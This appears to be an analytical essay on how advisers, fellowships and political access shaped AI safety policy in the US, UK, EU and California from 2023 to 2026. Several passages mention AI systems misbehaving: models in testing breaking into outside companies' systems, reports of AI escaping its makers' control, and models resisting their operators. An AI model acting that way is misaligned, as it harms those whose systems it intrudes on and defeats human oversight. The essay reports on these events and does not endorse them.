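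TechCongress is an older program with broader interests. Its 16th cohort consists of 15 technologists who advise congressional offices on subjects from data privacy to energy, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*. The hosts listed in TechCongress' *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* range from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to the Republican staff of the House committee on China. A few of the fellows mention AI governance, but others came to work on online safety for teenagers or on fraud, so not all of them count as AI safety insiders.

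Federal agencies can also borrow staff from universities and non-profits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, often with the lender still paying them. Donors other than effective altruists have used such arrangements. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how a philanthropic initiative of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt indirectly paid the salaries of White House science staff. Some experts took government jobs instead. The American AI Safety Institute hired Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, a hire that The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* presented as part of a takeover by people obsessed with AI doom.

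In 2025, the Federation of American Scientists ran a six-month, part-time fellowship on AI safety for people who wanted to stay outside government. Fellows got mentors, introductions to officials and help writing a proposal (Stephenson, Langevin and Gerhardt, 2025, *Policy Ideas for a Safer AI Future*). The scheme produced six memos, including one proposing a national centre on AI reliability and security, which added to the supply of ideas that Kingdon calls the policy stream.

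### The conflict-of-interest objection

In October 2023, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The article traced Open Philanthropy's money to Horizon, CSET and RAND, a large think tank that does much of its research for the US government. It also traced links to AI companies. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, a leading developer, in 2021, and an Open Philanthropy official sat on the company's board. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

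Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder has an interest, let alone draft laws on them. Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose Horizon fellow had recently come from OpenAI, was proposing to require companies to get a licence to develop advanced AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, expected licences to protect the few companies that could afford to comply. She and other critics also feared that talk of human extinction would distract Congress from harms that AI was already doing, such as bias and misinformation.

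Horizon replied that it does not take policy positions, choose which office a fellow joins, or screen applicants for their views on AI risk. But an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said fellows need not hold any particular worldview. Mike Levine, an Open Philanthropy spokesman, argued that rules for frontier models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic most and so help smaller rivals. Moskovitz promised to give any profits from Anthropic to charity.

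AI companies disagreed about licensing, which weakens the theory that the fellows were serving them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress for licensing, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed it. Congress never passed a licensing law. Politico established that fellows had access to policy discussions, and that at least two attended a closed Senate forum on AI, but it could not identify a clause that any of them had changed. The *Washington Examiner* had the same difficulty two years later. Senator Jim Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow before he introduced a bill giving American customers priority in buying advanced chips, but his office didn't answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had worked on it. Congress left the measure out of that year's final defence bill.

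Critics have a stronger case on disclosure, because they don't need to prove that anyone was biased. David Skaggs, a former board chair of the House's independent ethics office, told Politico that the public should know exactly who is paying such people. Executive branch disclosure rules were weak too. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* (2024) points out that agencies need not report borrowed staff to the government's central personnel office. Criticism came from the left as well as from Republicans such as Ted Cruz. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) accused the same think tanks of using their access to the Biden White House to promote an arms race.

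Supporters and critics agreed that offices accepted the fellows because they had almost nobody else who understood the technology. Zwetsloot said that government offices need their own experts partly so that corporate lobbyists can't overpower them, and that he hoped fellowships like his would become unnecessary. The need for expertise is a good reason to have the fellows, but it doesn't explain why a private foundation should pay them. Congress could remove most of the objection by paying for such staff itself.

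### The American executive order

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It contained over a hundred instructions to federal agencies, and section 4 mattered most for frontier models. As Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) explains, the order used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies building very large models tell the government about their training, cybersecurity and safety tests. The order did not require companies to get permission to release a model.

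Ben Buchanan, whom Biden had made his special adviser on AI in June 2023, was the official in charge of AI policy. Buchanan described the order to the Washington AI Network (2024) as the last of three steps. In May 2023 the White House called in the heads of the leading companies and asked for voluntary commitments. In July the companies returned with promises to test their models before release and publish reports on them. The order then turned some of those promises into legal duties. Buchanan's colleague Elizabeth Kelly, whom he called a "key partner" in the order, went on to run the American AI Safety Institute.

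Buchanan had come from CSET. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, recruited him under the 1970 act while serving in the White House. Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary and the federal government reimbursed the university, so taxpayers rather than donors paid for his White House work. CSET, however, depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy for funding.

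By 2023 Matheny was running RAND, where Jeff Alstott, another former White House official, had joined him. They were now outsiders with excellent access. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $15.5 million in April and May for work on AI and biosecurity, and Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million in October, the month of the order.

Senator Cruz makes the fullest case for RAND's influence in a hostile letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He cites Politico's reporting that Alstott and his colleagues gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4. He adds that the order included all six recommendations Alstott had made at a Senate hearing. A RAND spokesperson said RAND had only provided initial recommendations for some provisions. But according to the *Washington Examiner*, Matheny had told an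 internal meeting shortly before the signing that RAND's analysis had informed "a key executive action".

Six out of six is less conclusive than it sounds, because Alstott testified on 19 September, less than six weeks before Biden signed. If RAND was already helping with the draft, some of his recommendations may have described what was in it. Other ideas were older. Sella Nevo, who ran a RAND research centre, said in VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* that the provisions on protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, came from the voluntary commitments. The boldest idea, a detailed licensing proposal that Alstott had circulated in April, did not get through. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional aides from both parties.

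Biden would almost certainly have signed some order without RAND. His chief of staff wanted to move quickly, and officials told Landers and Barr that he was "involved at every turn". Even Barack Obama was meeting company heads and passing on advice. RAND probably affected the details of section 4, and may have saved an overstretched White House some time.

If none of the people from CSET and RAND, who had spent years on AI and national security, had been in government, the 2023 order might have said less about weapons and not required companies to report safety tests. It might have read more like the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the same White House published in 2022 and which was mostly about discrimination, privacy and similar harms. Removing just one person would have changed much less. Matheny had hired from his own former think tank, and his second choice might well have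 come from there too.

### Britain's taskforce and institute

In the spring of 2023, the British ministry responsible for AI employed about 1,500 civil servants, one of whom, Nitarshan Rajkumar, was a frontier AI researcher. He had paused his PhD to join in April. The staffing figures come from the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), whose chairman, the investor Ian Hogarth, credits Rajkumar with materially influencing the government's plans.

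Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who knew the heads of the leading AI companies personally, helped design the taskforce, according to TIME. He and his colleagues modelled it on the unit that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. This fits Hemesath and Wenzelburger's argument that governments facing an unfamiliar danger copy measures from another field. *On the UK Summit* mentions two sets of proposals from outsiders in July 2023, but by then the government had already announced the taskforce and an international summit.

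The decisive support came from Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes a May 2023 meeting in Downing Street with Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Sunak surprised his visitors by asking about AI's risks, and got each of them to agree to let the taskforce test new models before release.

Nobody had settled what this access meant. British officials asked for the model weights, the companies refused, and the officials dropped the request once they realised they could run most of their tests through a chat interface. They still worried that company staff would watch the tests and adjust the models to pass. The companies eventually agreed not to log the tests or make individual testers identify themselves. Sunak's access to three chief executives had produced a promise in one afternoon, but the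 companies kept most of the bargaining power.

Hogarth reported directly to both Sunak and the technology minister. He wrote that within 11 weeks the taskforce had researchers with more than 50 years of combined experience at the frontier, compared with Rajkumar's three. It also brought in partners and secondees from non-profits, including RAND and the Center for AI Safety. Hogarth gave equal credit to civil servants, particularly Ollie Ilott, who had led the prime minister's domestic private office. Researchers who can test a model for dangerous biological knowledge don't usually know how to get Treasury approval for a new unit.

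Sunak held the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, where Clifford led the negotiations. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI risks, and several leading companies agreed to let government institutes test their models. On the second day, the government turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute (UK government, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). Gill's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* treats the summit as a personal gamble by the prime minister.

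A handful of insiders probably made more difference here than in the other three cases. A British prime minister can set up a unit without asking Parliament, nobody had organised against this one, and the ministry had no other staff who could have built it. Without Clifford, Hogarth and the researchers they attracted, Sunak might still have held a summit, but he would more likely have ended up with a declaration and a small policy team than with a laboratory. Much of the evidence for this comes from Hogarth's own report and from flattering profiles, so it may overstate the insiders' influence. Critics saw their closeness to government as a danger. Byline Times (2023) reported an investigation that warned of undue private influence on the taskforce and noted the effective altruists among its members.

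It is less clear whether the institute has made AI safer. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release, with about ten times the budget of its American counterpart. But it often doesn't publish its results or reveal whether a company acted on them. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* describes the institute as respected in Washington and Brussels but unable to impose decisions.

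### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

ChatGPT was released while the EU was still working on its AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed 19 months earlier, in April 2021 (*Taxonomy to Regulation*, 2024). That draft sorted AI systems by use, so software for screening job applicants faced stricter rules than a video game. It had few provisions suited to a model that could do thousands of different things.

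Some people had noticed the issue of general-purpose AI before ChatGPT's release. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023) cites a paper on defining such systems that The Future Society, a non-profit, published in September 2022, and a report that industry groups wanted the EU's AI Act to exclude them. The member governments adopted their joint position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, and it already contained provisions on general-purpose AI. ChatGPT then made ministers care about what had been a specialists' dispute. In Howlett's classification this was a spillover window, since advocates could attach their proposal to a law that was already being negotiated.

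The final act requires all developers of general-purpose models to produce technical documentation and disclose information about their training data. Only developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them and report incidents. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations (*The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology*, 2024) poses such a risk. Because the act is an EU regulation, it binds companies without any further national law (*What Does AI Success Look Like?*, 2026).

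Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache negotiated for the European Parliament, which wanted binding rules for these models. The best-placed insiders on the other side were national leaders. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes how Emmanuel Macron openly lobbied for exemptions for open-source developers such as the French company Mistral, while American technology companies lobbied in public and in private. Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022, also helped Mistral. In the resulting compromise, open-source developers got some exemptions, but not for models with systemic risk.

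The act would have passed without any AI safety advocates, and after ChatGPT it would probably have included some rules for general-purpose models. The second level of duties is harder to explain without those advocates. Copyright holders and consumer groups had little reason to ask for safety testing of the largest models, and several big governments resisted binding rules late in the talks. The obvious supporters of such testing were people who worried about extreme risks. The public record doesn't show which of them persuaded whom, so any estimate of an individual's influence would be a guess.

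### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue them if their negligence led to a catastrophe. Both houses passed it after several rounds of amendments. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that a law based on a model's size and cost could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous.

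Newsom then asked a group of academics to advise him. One of its leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. It recommended more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener rewrote his new bill, SB 53, to follow the report, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

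The new law is much milder and omits the liability provisions that had alarmed the industry. It relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports, and companies must report incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The maximum penalty is $1 million, a very small sum for a company spending billions on computing.

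Wiener mattered a great deal, because there would have been no second bill without a legislator willing to try again. In Mintrom's terms, he was a persistent policy entrepreneur who also had a vote. But Newsom made the decision, and mostly the content changed between the two bills. The academics, who held no government posts, gave a governor who had just rejected one AI safety law a respectable reason to accept another. Wiener's staff could not have had that kind of influence because they wrote the bill.

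California's experience may be more typical than it looks. *Regulating AI* (2026) found that 31 states had assigned committees to study AI. It also cites research showing that states with such committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws on AI. States that already cared about AI were presumably also more likely to appoint a committee, so the committees may explain only part of the difference.

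New York's RAISE Act gives some idea of what would have happened without Wiener. Its sponsor in the state assembly, Alex Bores, is a former software engineer, so the legislature had technical knowledge of its own. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to the Californian text. It gives companies 72 hours to report incidents and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeat offences. If California had done nothing, New York might still have legislated, but Hochul would have had no model to copy, and companies could have argued more strongly that one state was acting alone.

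### How long the decisions lasted

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and 448 days after Biden signed it. He had promised to do so during the campaign. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, had also objected to the order on legal grounds, arguing that it stretched a law meant for boosting production to cover the disclosure of information.

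| Decision | Legal form | Start | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Presidential order | October 2023 | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| US AI Safety Institute | Unit of a federal department | November 2023 | Still testing models, under the name CAISI since June 2025 |
| British AI Safety Institute | Unit of a ministry | November 2023 | Still testing models, under the name AI Security Institute since February 2025 |
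| EU rules for general-purpose models | Regulation | In force August 2024 | Duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine anyone |
| SB 53 | State statute | Signed September 2025 | Due to take effect in January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | State statute | Signed December 2025 | Not yet in effect |

Statutes are harder to undo. Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, but a president generally can't override a state statute without an act of Congress. The two American statutes were only months old, so their survival to the end of the year is very little evidence that they will last.

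The British institute survived because the Conservatives had never made it a party issue, so Labour had no reason to close it after winning the July 2024 election. Legal form also can't explain its survival, since no statute protected it and Labour could have closed it as easily as Trump revoked the order. The American institute was more vulnerable because it began as part of an order that one party had promised to repeal. It kept a role by changing its name and emphasis, but its first director left within weeks of Trump's inauguration.

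The estimate of what one adviser is worth assumed that a law had an even chance of lasting. The chance should be lower for an order signed a year before a close election, on a subject that the other side has begun to attack. The officials who wrote Biden's order knew that it was fragile, but they used it because Congress was not going to pass anything similar. An order that lasts 15 months can still be better than a bill that never passes, and this one started the institute, which outlasted the order.

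### Did the window open too early?

Leicht (2024) argues in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, a Tech Policy Press essay, that the window opened before most of the harms safety advocates feared had occurred. Advocates therefore had to seek rules for technology that did not yet exist, such as models that could help with large cyberattacks or escape their users' control.

Leicht thinks that this did lasting damage. To justify strict rules, advocates had to describe frightening scenarios, and officials remembered the scenarios better than the caveats. When later evidence suggested that AI gave little help with biological weapons at the time, the people who had emphasised that danger lost credibility. Regulation also created paperwork immediately, while its benefit was that it might prevent a disaster ten years later. The fight over SB 1047 taught opponents of regulation to work together,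 which would help them organise faster against the next bill. Leicht would have preferred advocates to spend the window building and protecting institutions like the British one.

Later events have partly contradicted him. He expected the opponents of SB 1047 to be more effective next time, but California and New York both passed laws within about a year, without an AI disaster to prompt them. One could argue that these laws passed because they required so little, which supports his view that SB 1047 overreached. But a failed strong bill can also make a weaker one look reasonable, and Newsom might not have commissioned a report on frontier AI if he hadn't needed something to offer after the veto.

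The harms also arrived sooner than his advice allowed for. In 2026, less than two years after the essay, models being tested broke into outside companies' systems. The AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law, and another year passed before its duties for general-purpose models applied. If European advocates had waited for such an incident before asking for incident reporting, they would have started from nothing in the summer of 2026. Leicht does say his argument assumes that risks grow fairly smoothly, and that it is less persuasive if danger may come in sudden jumps.

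His claim about credibility is plausible, but he offers no survey or named official to support it. How much credibility matters depends on whether one expects more policy windows. In 2023 many people assumed there would be only one. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and a critic of the Open Philanthropy network, told Politico that people felt they would "get one shot" before Congress lost interest. Anyone who believed that had good reason to ask for everything at once. Congress largely did lose interest, but the states did not, and an advocate who had alienated everyone in Sacramento over SB 1047 would have had little influence there a year later.

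The preference for institutions is easier to accept, but the British institute avoided organised opposition largely because it could not compel companies to do anything. Its officials gave up on model weights in 2023 partly because they needed the companies' goodwill, and they have depended on it ever since.

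## What did access to the White House decide in 2026?

In 2026 the Trump administration, which had revoked Biden's AI order on its first day, began asking AI companies to show it their models before release. It also dropped one head of its testing unit, lost the next, and put the country's intelligence chief in charge of AI policy. Each of these decisions has three possible explanations. Someone with access to the president or his closest aides may have persuaded them, events may have left the administration little choice, or Trump may have done what he already wanted to do.

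Much of the evidence comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. They know things that no public record shows, but many had taken sides in the disputes they described, and an official who lost an argument has reason to blame a billionaire's phone call rather than problems with his own draft. Public records document the orders, letters and appointments but mostly don't show the motives behind them.

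### The alarm over Mythos

Early in 2026, the administration and Anthropic fought over how the Pentagon could use the company's models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use them in fully autonomous weapons or to watch Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be able to use them in any way it considered lawful, and tried to declare the company a supply chain risk. Boak and O'Brien (2026) report in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* that in February Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's chatbot Claude and promised that his administration "will not do business with them again!" A federal judge blocked the ban in March.

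On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it said could beat human experts at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It restricted the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems first. Ten days later, an unnamed White House official said Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, would meet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Events explain most of this reversal, because Trump had said he wanted nothing to do with Anthropic. Anthropic's warnings also had outside support. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and called it a "step up" from earlier models. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI czar and often accused Anthropic of scaremongering, said on his podcast that this time the risk was "more on the real side". By early May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had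 matched Mythos, so the administration could no longer avoid the problem by quarrelling with one company.

Access had more to do with how the administration understood the problem. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, which relies heavily on unnamed sources, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. Wiles, a political strategist who had not usually dealt with AI, took his concerns seriously and helped to reopen contact with Anthropic. Both could recognise a threat to banks without having an opinion on whether AI might one day escape human control.

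Officials had apparently known about Mythos since February. One of them told Politico so, according to The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump’s Sudden U-Turn*. Unnamed insiders describe days of round-the-clock alarm in Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026), but that alarm came only with the model's preview and staged release. If both accounts are right, somebody in government knowing about the model wasn't enough to cause alarm. Without Bessent, another official would probably have raised the alarm in April, since the Pentagon was worried too, but the response might then have started with weapons or China instead of banks.

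### Collin Burns's few days at CAISI

In the same month, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to run CAISI, its testing unit. Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and had worked at Anthropic since December 2024. Within days, he no longer had the job.

MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, cites a *Washington Post* report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised where he had worked. The Commerce Department gave a milder account in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). It said it had picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still going through the paperwork, and it thanked Burns for his willingness to serve.

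Politics explains why Burns lost his post better than events do. The government had just been alarmed by a model built by Anthropic, and probably few people available to it understood such models better than Burns. People usually learn about frontier models by working for a leading developer, but that experience seems to have disqualified him. Mitchell's article appeared six days after the news of Wiles's planned meeting with Amodei. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, could get access to the White House without a government post, while Burns, his former employee, lost his post before he could use it.

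Whether the government lost much is less clear. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. In early May, soon after he took over, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Burns might have designed better tests, but Fall, the runner-up, could evidently do at least part of the job.

### The call on 21 May

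At the end of April, the Office of the National Cyber Director, led by Sean Cairncross, began discussing an executive order with the big AI companies. TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026) repeats Politico's account, which relies on two anonymous senior officials. Under the draft, companies would voluntarily show the government new models before releasing them. The office's lawyers asked company representatives to sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then commented on the wording and said what they couldn't accept. The draft skipped the usual round of comments from other agencies. One of the officials said all the companies had agreed to comply.

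Trump was due to sign on 21 May. Hours before the ceremony, Sacks phoned him and, according to that official, said, "I think you're making a mistake." The Daily Beast reports that Sacks had supported the draft until then. Trump called off the signing. Sacks had left his White House job earlier in the year and by then sat on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which advises but has no power over executive orders, so he was effectively an outsider with excellent access.

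This is the clearest case in 2026 of access changing a decision, because the ceremony was already scheduled and Trump would very probably have signed that day without any calls. It is less clear how much of the effect was due to Sacks. R&D World, a trade magazine, reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also called, so any one of the three might have been enough. According to the magazine, all three objected to a 90-day review window that would slow American companies in their race with China.

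The callers were also telling Trump something he was inclined to believe. Associated Press' *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026) reports that he said he postponed the order because the policy might weaken America's advantage in AI. Hegseth and his deputy Emil Michael, who held two of the most senior posts in the Pentagon, reportedly wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos than the draft contained, but they got no restrictions at all that day.

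The drafters' secrecy may have made the order easier to stop. Excluding opponents, one of the tactics Johannesson and Qvist describe, can work well in a committee but is much less useful against people who can phone the president. A normal interagency review would have taken longer and probably leaked, but it might have revealed the objection to 90 days while there was still time to change the number.

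### What the delay changed

Trump signed a similar order on 2 June, twelve days after he called off the first. R&D World describes the two as nearly identical. According to Tolomia (2026), the new order gave the government up to 30 days with a model before outside organisations got it. The callers had therefore delayed the policy by less than two weeks and cut the review period by 60 days, or two thirds. That cut matters a good deal to a company racing its rivals, although participation was still voluntary.

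Events best explain why the order returned so quickly, since the calls had not made models like Mythos any less worrying. Insiders also mattered if Politico's sources are right that Wiles and Bessent favoured voluntary early access throughout, because Trump signed roughly that policy. One official had described the order in May as "postponed" rather than cancelled.

The resemblance to Biden's policy was awkward for an administration that had campaigned against that policy. Goldman (2026) had already pointed out the resemblance in early May in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*. Biden's order required companies to report their own safety tests, whereas Trump's requested access to the model itself but required nothing. The White House said the difference was working "hand-in-hand with American industry" (quoted in JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling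 for government access to frontier AI models*). Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, replied that companies could still release powerful models without meaningful evaluation.

The order also changed who in government would judge the models. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, and to decide how capable a model must be before the order covers it. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

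The Treasury is an unusual place to put the testing of hacking skills. Its role fits with Bessent's influence since April, but any Treasury secretary might have asked for a part because the department also looks after the security of the financial system. The emphasis on cybersecurity had also lasted. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), starts with the defence of government networks and critical infrastructure. Specialists who worried mainly about biological weapons or models resisting their operators had gained little from the alarm over Mythos.

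### CAISI stops publishing

On 9 June, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in CAISI because of national-security concerns. On 26 June, Republican senator Ted Budd, citing reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings, asked the administration to let it publish as much as possible. He argued that its work helped American researchers and had exposed security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

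Budd belonged to the president's party and was asking for something that would mostly embarrass China, but this made little difference. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. By then, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. CAISI was still not publishing in November, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

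The reason for the halt is hard to establish. An agency that has just learned that models can break into computer systems may sensibly hesitate to publish details of how well they do it. That reason applies less to the evaluations of Chinese models Budd mentioned, because they gave American companies warnings about products they might otherwise have used.

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, but Budd addressed his letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and only copied Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) may explain why. It relays a report in The Information, based on an unnamed Commerce official, that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to co-manage CAISI around April. If so, CAISI lost part of its independence at the invitation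 of the secretary responsible for it, before the public argument about it began.

### Export controls on Anthropic

In June, Lutnick put pressure on Anthropic without needing CAISI, by sending the company a letter that imposed export controls. The dispute that followed led to the takedown of its Fable and Mythos models. Axios described the controls as "effectively creating a licensing regime" that might later extend to other companies. Lutnick used a power his department already had to achieve something similar to the licensing proposals of 2023, which never became law.

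The causes are difficult to separate. Amazon had taken concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Bessent, so a company's access played some part. The administration had also been feuding with Anthropic for months and may have been quicker to act against it than against a friendlier company. Whatever Amazon had noticed counts as an event, but a much less public one than the announcement of Mythos.

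The letter also improved Lutnick's position. Unnamed sources told Axios that he had once been out of favour, partly because he went off message in television interviews. After the letter, he led talks on access to advanced models on the sidelines of the G7 summit and stood beside Trump at the press conference, while Fall held technical meetings in Washington. "He's fixing a problem. He's not being a problem," a senior official said of Lutnick. Lutnick used the legal authority of his post first and got the access afterwards, although advice about government careers tends to assume that access has to come before influence.

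Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*) that the appointment had always been temporary, although in April the department's spokesman had described him simply as the next director. Arvind Raman, who heads CAISI's parent institute, became acting director. The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but the job was still open in November.

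### Daily meetings and a "hoax"

By September, senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to discuss possible safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). Raw Story's *Trump frantically papers over disputes in his White House* (2026) reports that unnamed officials told the *New York Times* they were also arguing in private about whether AI could destabilise the economy. In public, Trump was calling warnings about human extinction a "hoax".

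Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* reports that the White House had completed a framework for reviewing some frontier models before release, but had not published it. Officials were also considering a new body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Unnamed sources described Lutnick's department and Kratsios's office as rivals for control of AI policy, which a White House spokesperson dismissed as "fake news". Sacks, by then an outside adviser, told the G20's technology ministers by video that he opposed creating a regulator.

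September is the best test of whether access could outweigh the president's own preference, because access was plentiful. Some of the most senior people in government had worked on the subject for months and were meeting with each other daily, yet the president was still saying in public that there was nothing to worry about. On 25 September, Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping. Still, Trump's public remarks are an imperfect guide to what he would sign. He had postponed the spring order, saying it could hold America back, and then signed a version of it.

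On 29 September Trump met the heads of leading technology companies at the White House. He signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, and the executives signed a separate accord (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". Vice President JD Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

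The Associated Press links the accord to alarming reports that AI systems had escaped their makers' control, including the break-ins during testing that summer. Trump thinks the danger is a hoax and had no other obvious reason to ask for an accord, so those events probably explain why there was one, but they don't explain its form. By November the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies kept their promises. That suited both the companies and Trump, so it is unclear from the outcome whether they influenced him or he already agreed with them.

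### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. He put Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Vance and Bessent are members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

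Trump's announcement gave the Super Intelligence Force the job of keeping America ahead in AI and protecting the interests of all Americans (quoted in ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). The force was also supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

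Trump seems to have chosen Clayton because he trusted him. Clayton is a corporate lawyer who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, and he had appeared before the Senate for his intelligence job only in July. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, points out that the appointment put a spy chief in charge of broad discussions about domestic technology and the economy. The appointment at least settled, for the moment, which official was supposed to coordinate the others.

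The administration soon brought the testing unit closer to the White House as well. By October the unit was called CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" added to its name. Reuters relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. An unnamed White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press anonymously that CAISSI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the unit.

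Supporters of the arrangement think it could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. The unit has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Being near the decision-makers should also make it more likely that someone asks for its advice, and the chance of being asked was one of the most important factors in the estimate of an insider's value. If "coordination problems" meant that test results were reaching the White House late or not at all, moving three people may have been a sensible remedy.

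Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress findings to please the president or the industry. The Associated Press compares CAISSI with the federal agency that crash-tests cars and publishes the data. If officials softened a verdict to favor a carmaker, anyone could compare it with the published results. CAISSI had stopped publishing months before its staff began answering to the White House, so outsiders cannot make that comparison. The critics did not point to any altered finding, but one would be hard to detect without published results.

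### Generalists and specialists

The people who mattered most in 2026 came from politics, finance and law, whereas Ben Buchanan, who ran AI policy under Biden, was a specialist. Wiles and Bessent turned the alarm over Mythos into a policy, Lutnick imposed the export controls, and Clayton got the coordinating job. Burns, the researcher who came closest to an important post, hardly had time to start.

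Specialists still mattered. The generalists learned what Mythos could do from people who had tested it. Cairncross's office negotiated the text of the spring order, and when his head of policy, Thomas Lind, made plans to leave in June, Axios wrote that the administration was losing technical expertise. The reporting probably also exaggerates the importance of famous people, because sources talk about who won an argument between cabinet members. An official who changed a definition in the June order would not appear in such stories, and the work of congressional aides on bills is just as easy to overlook.

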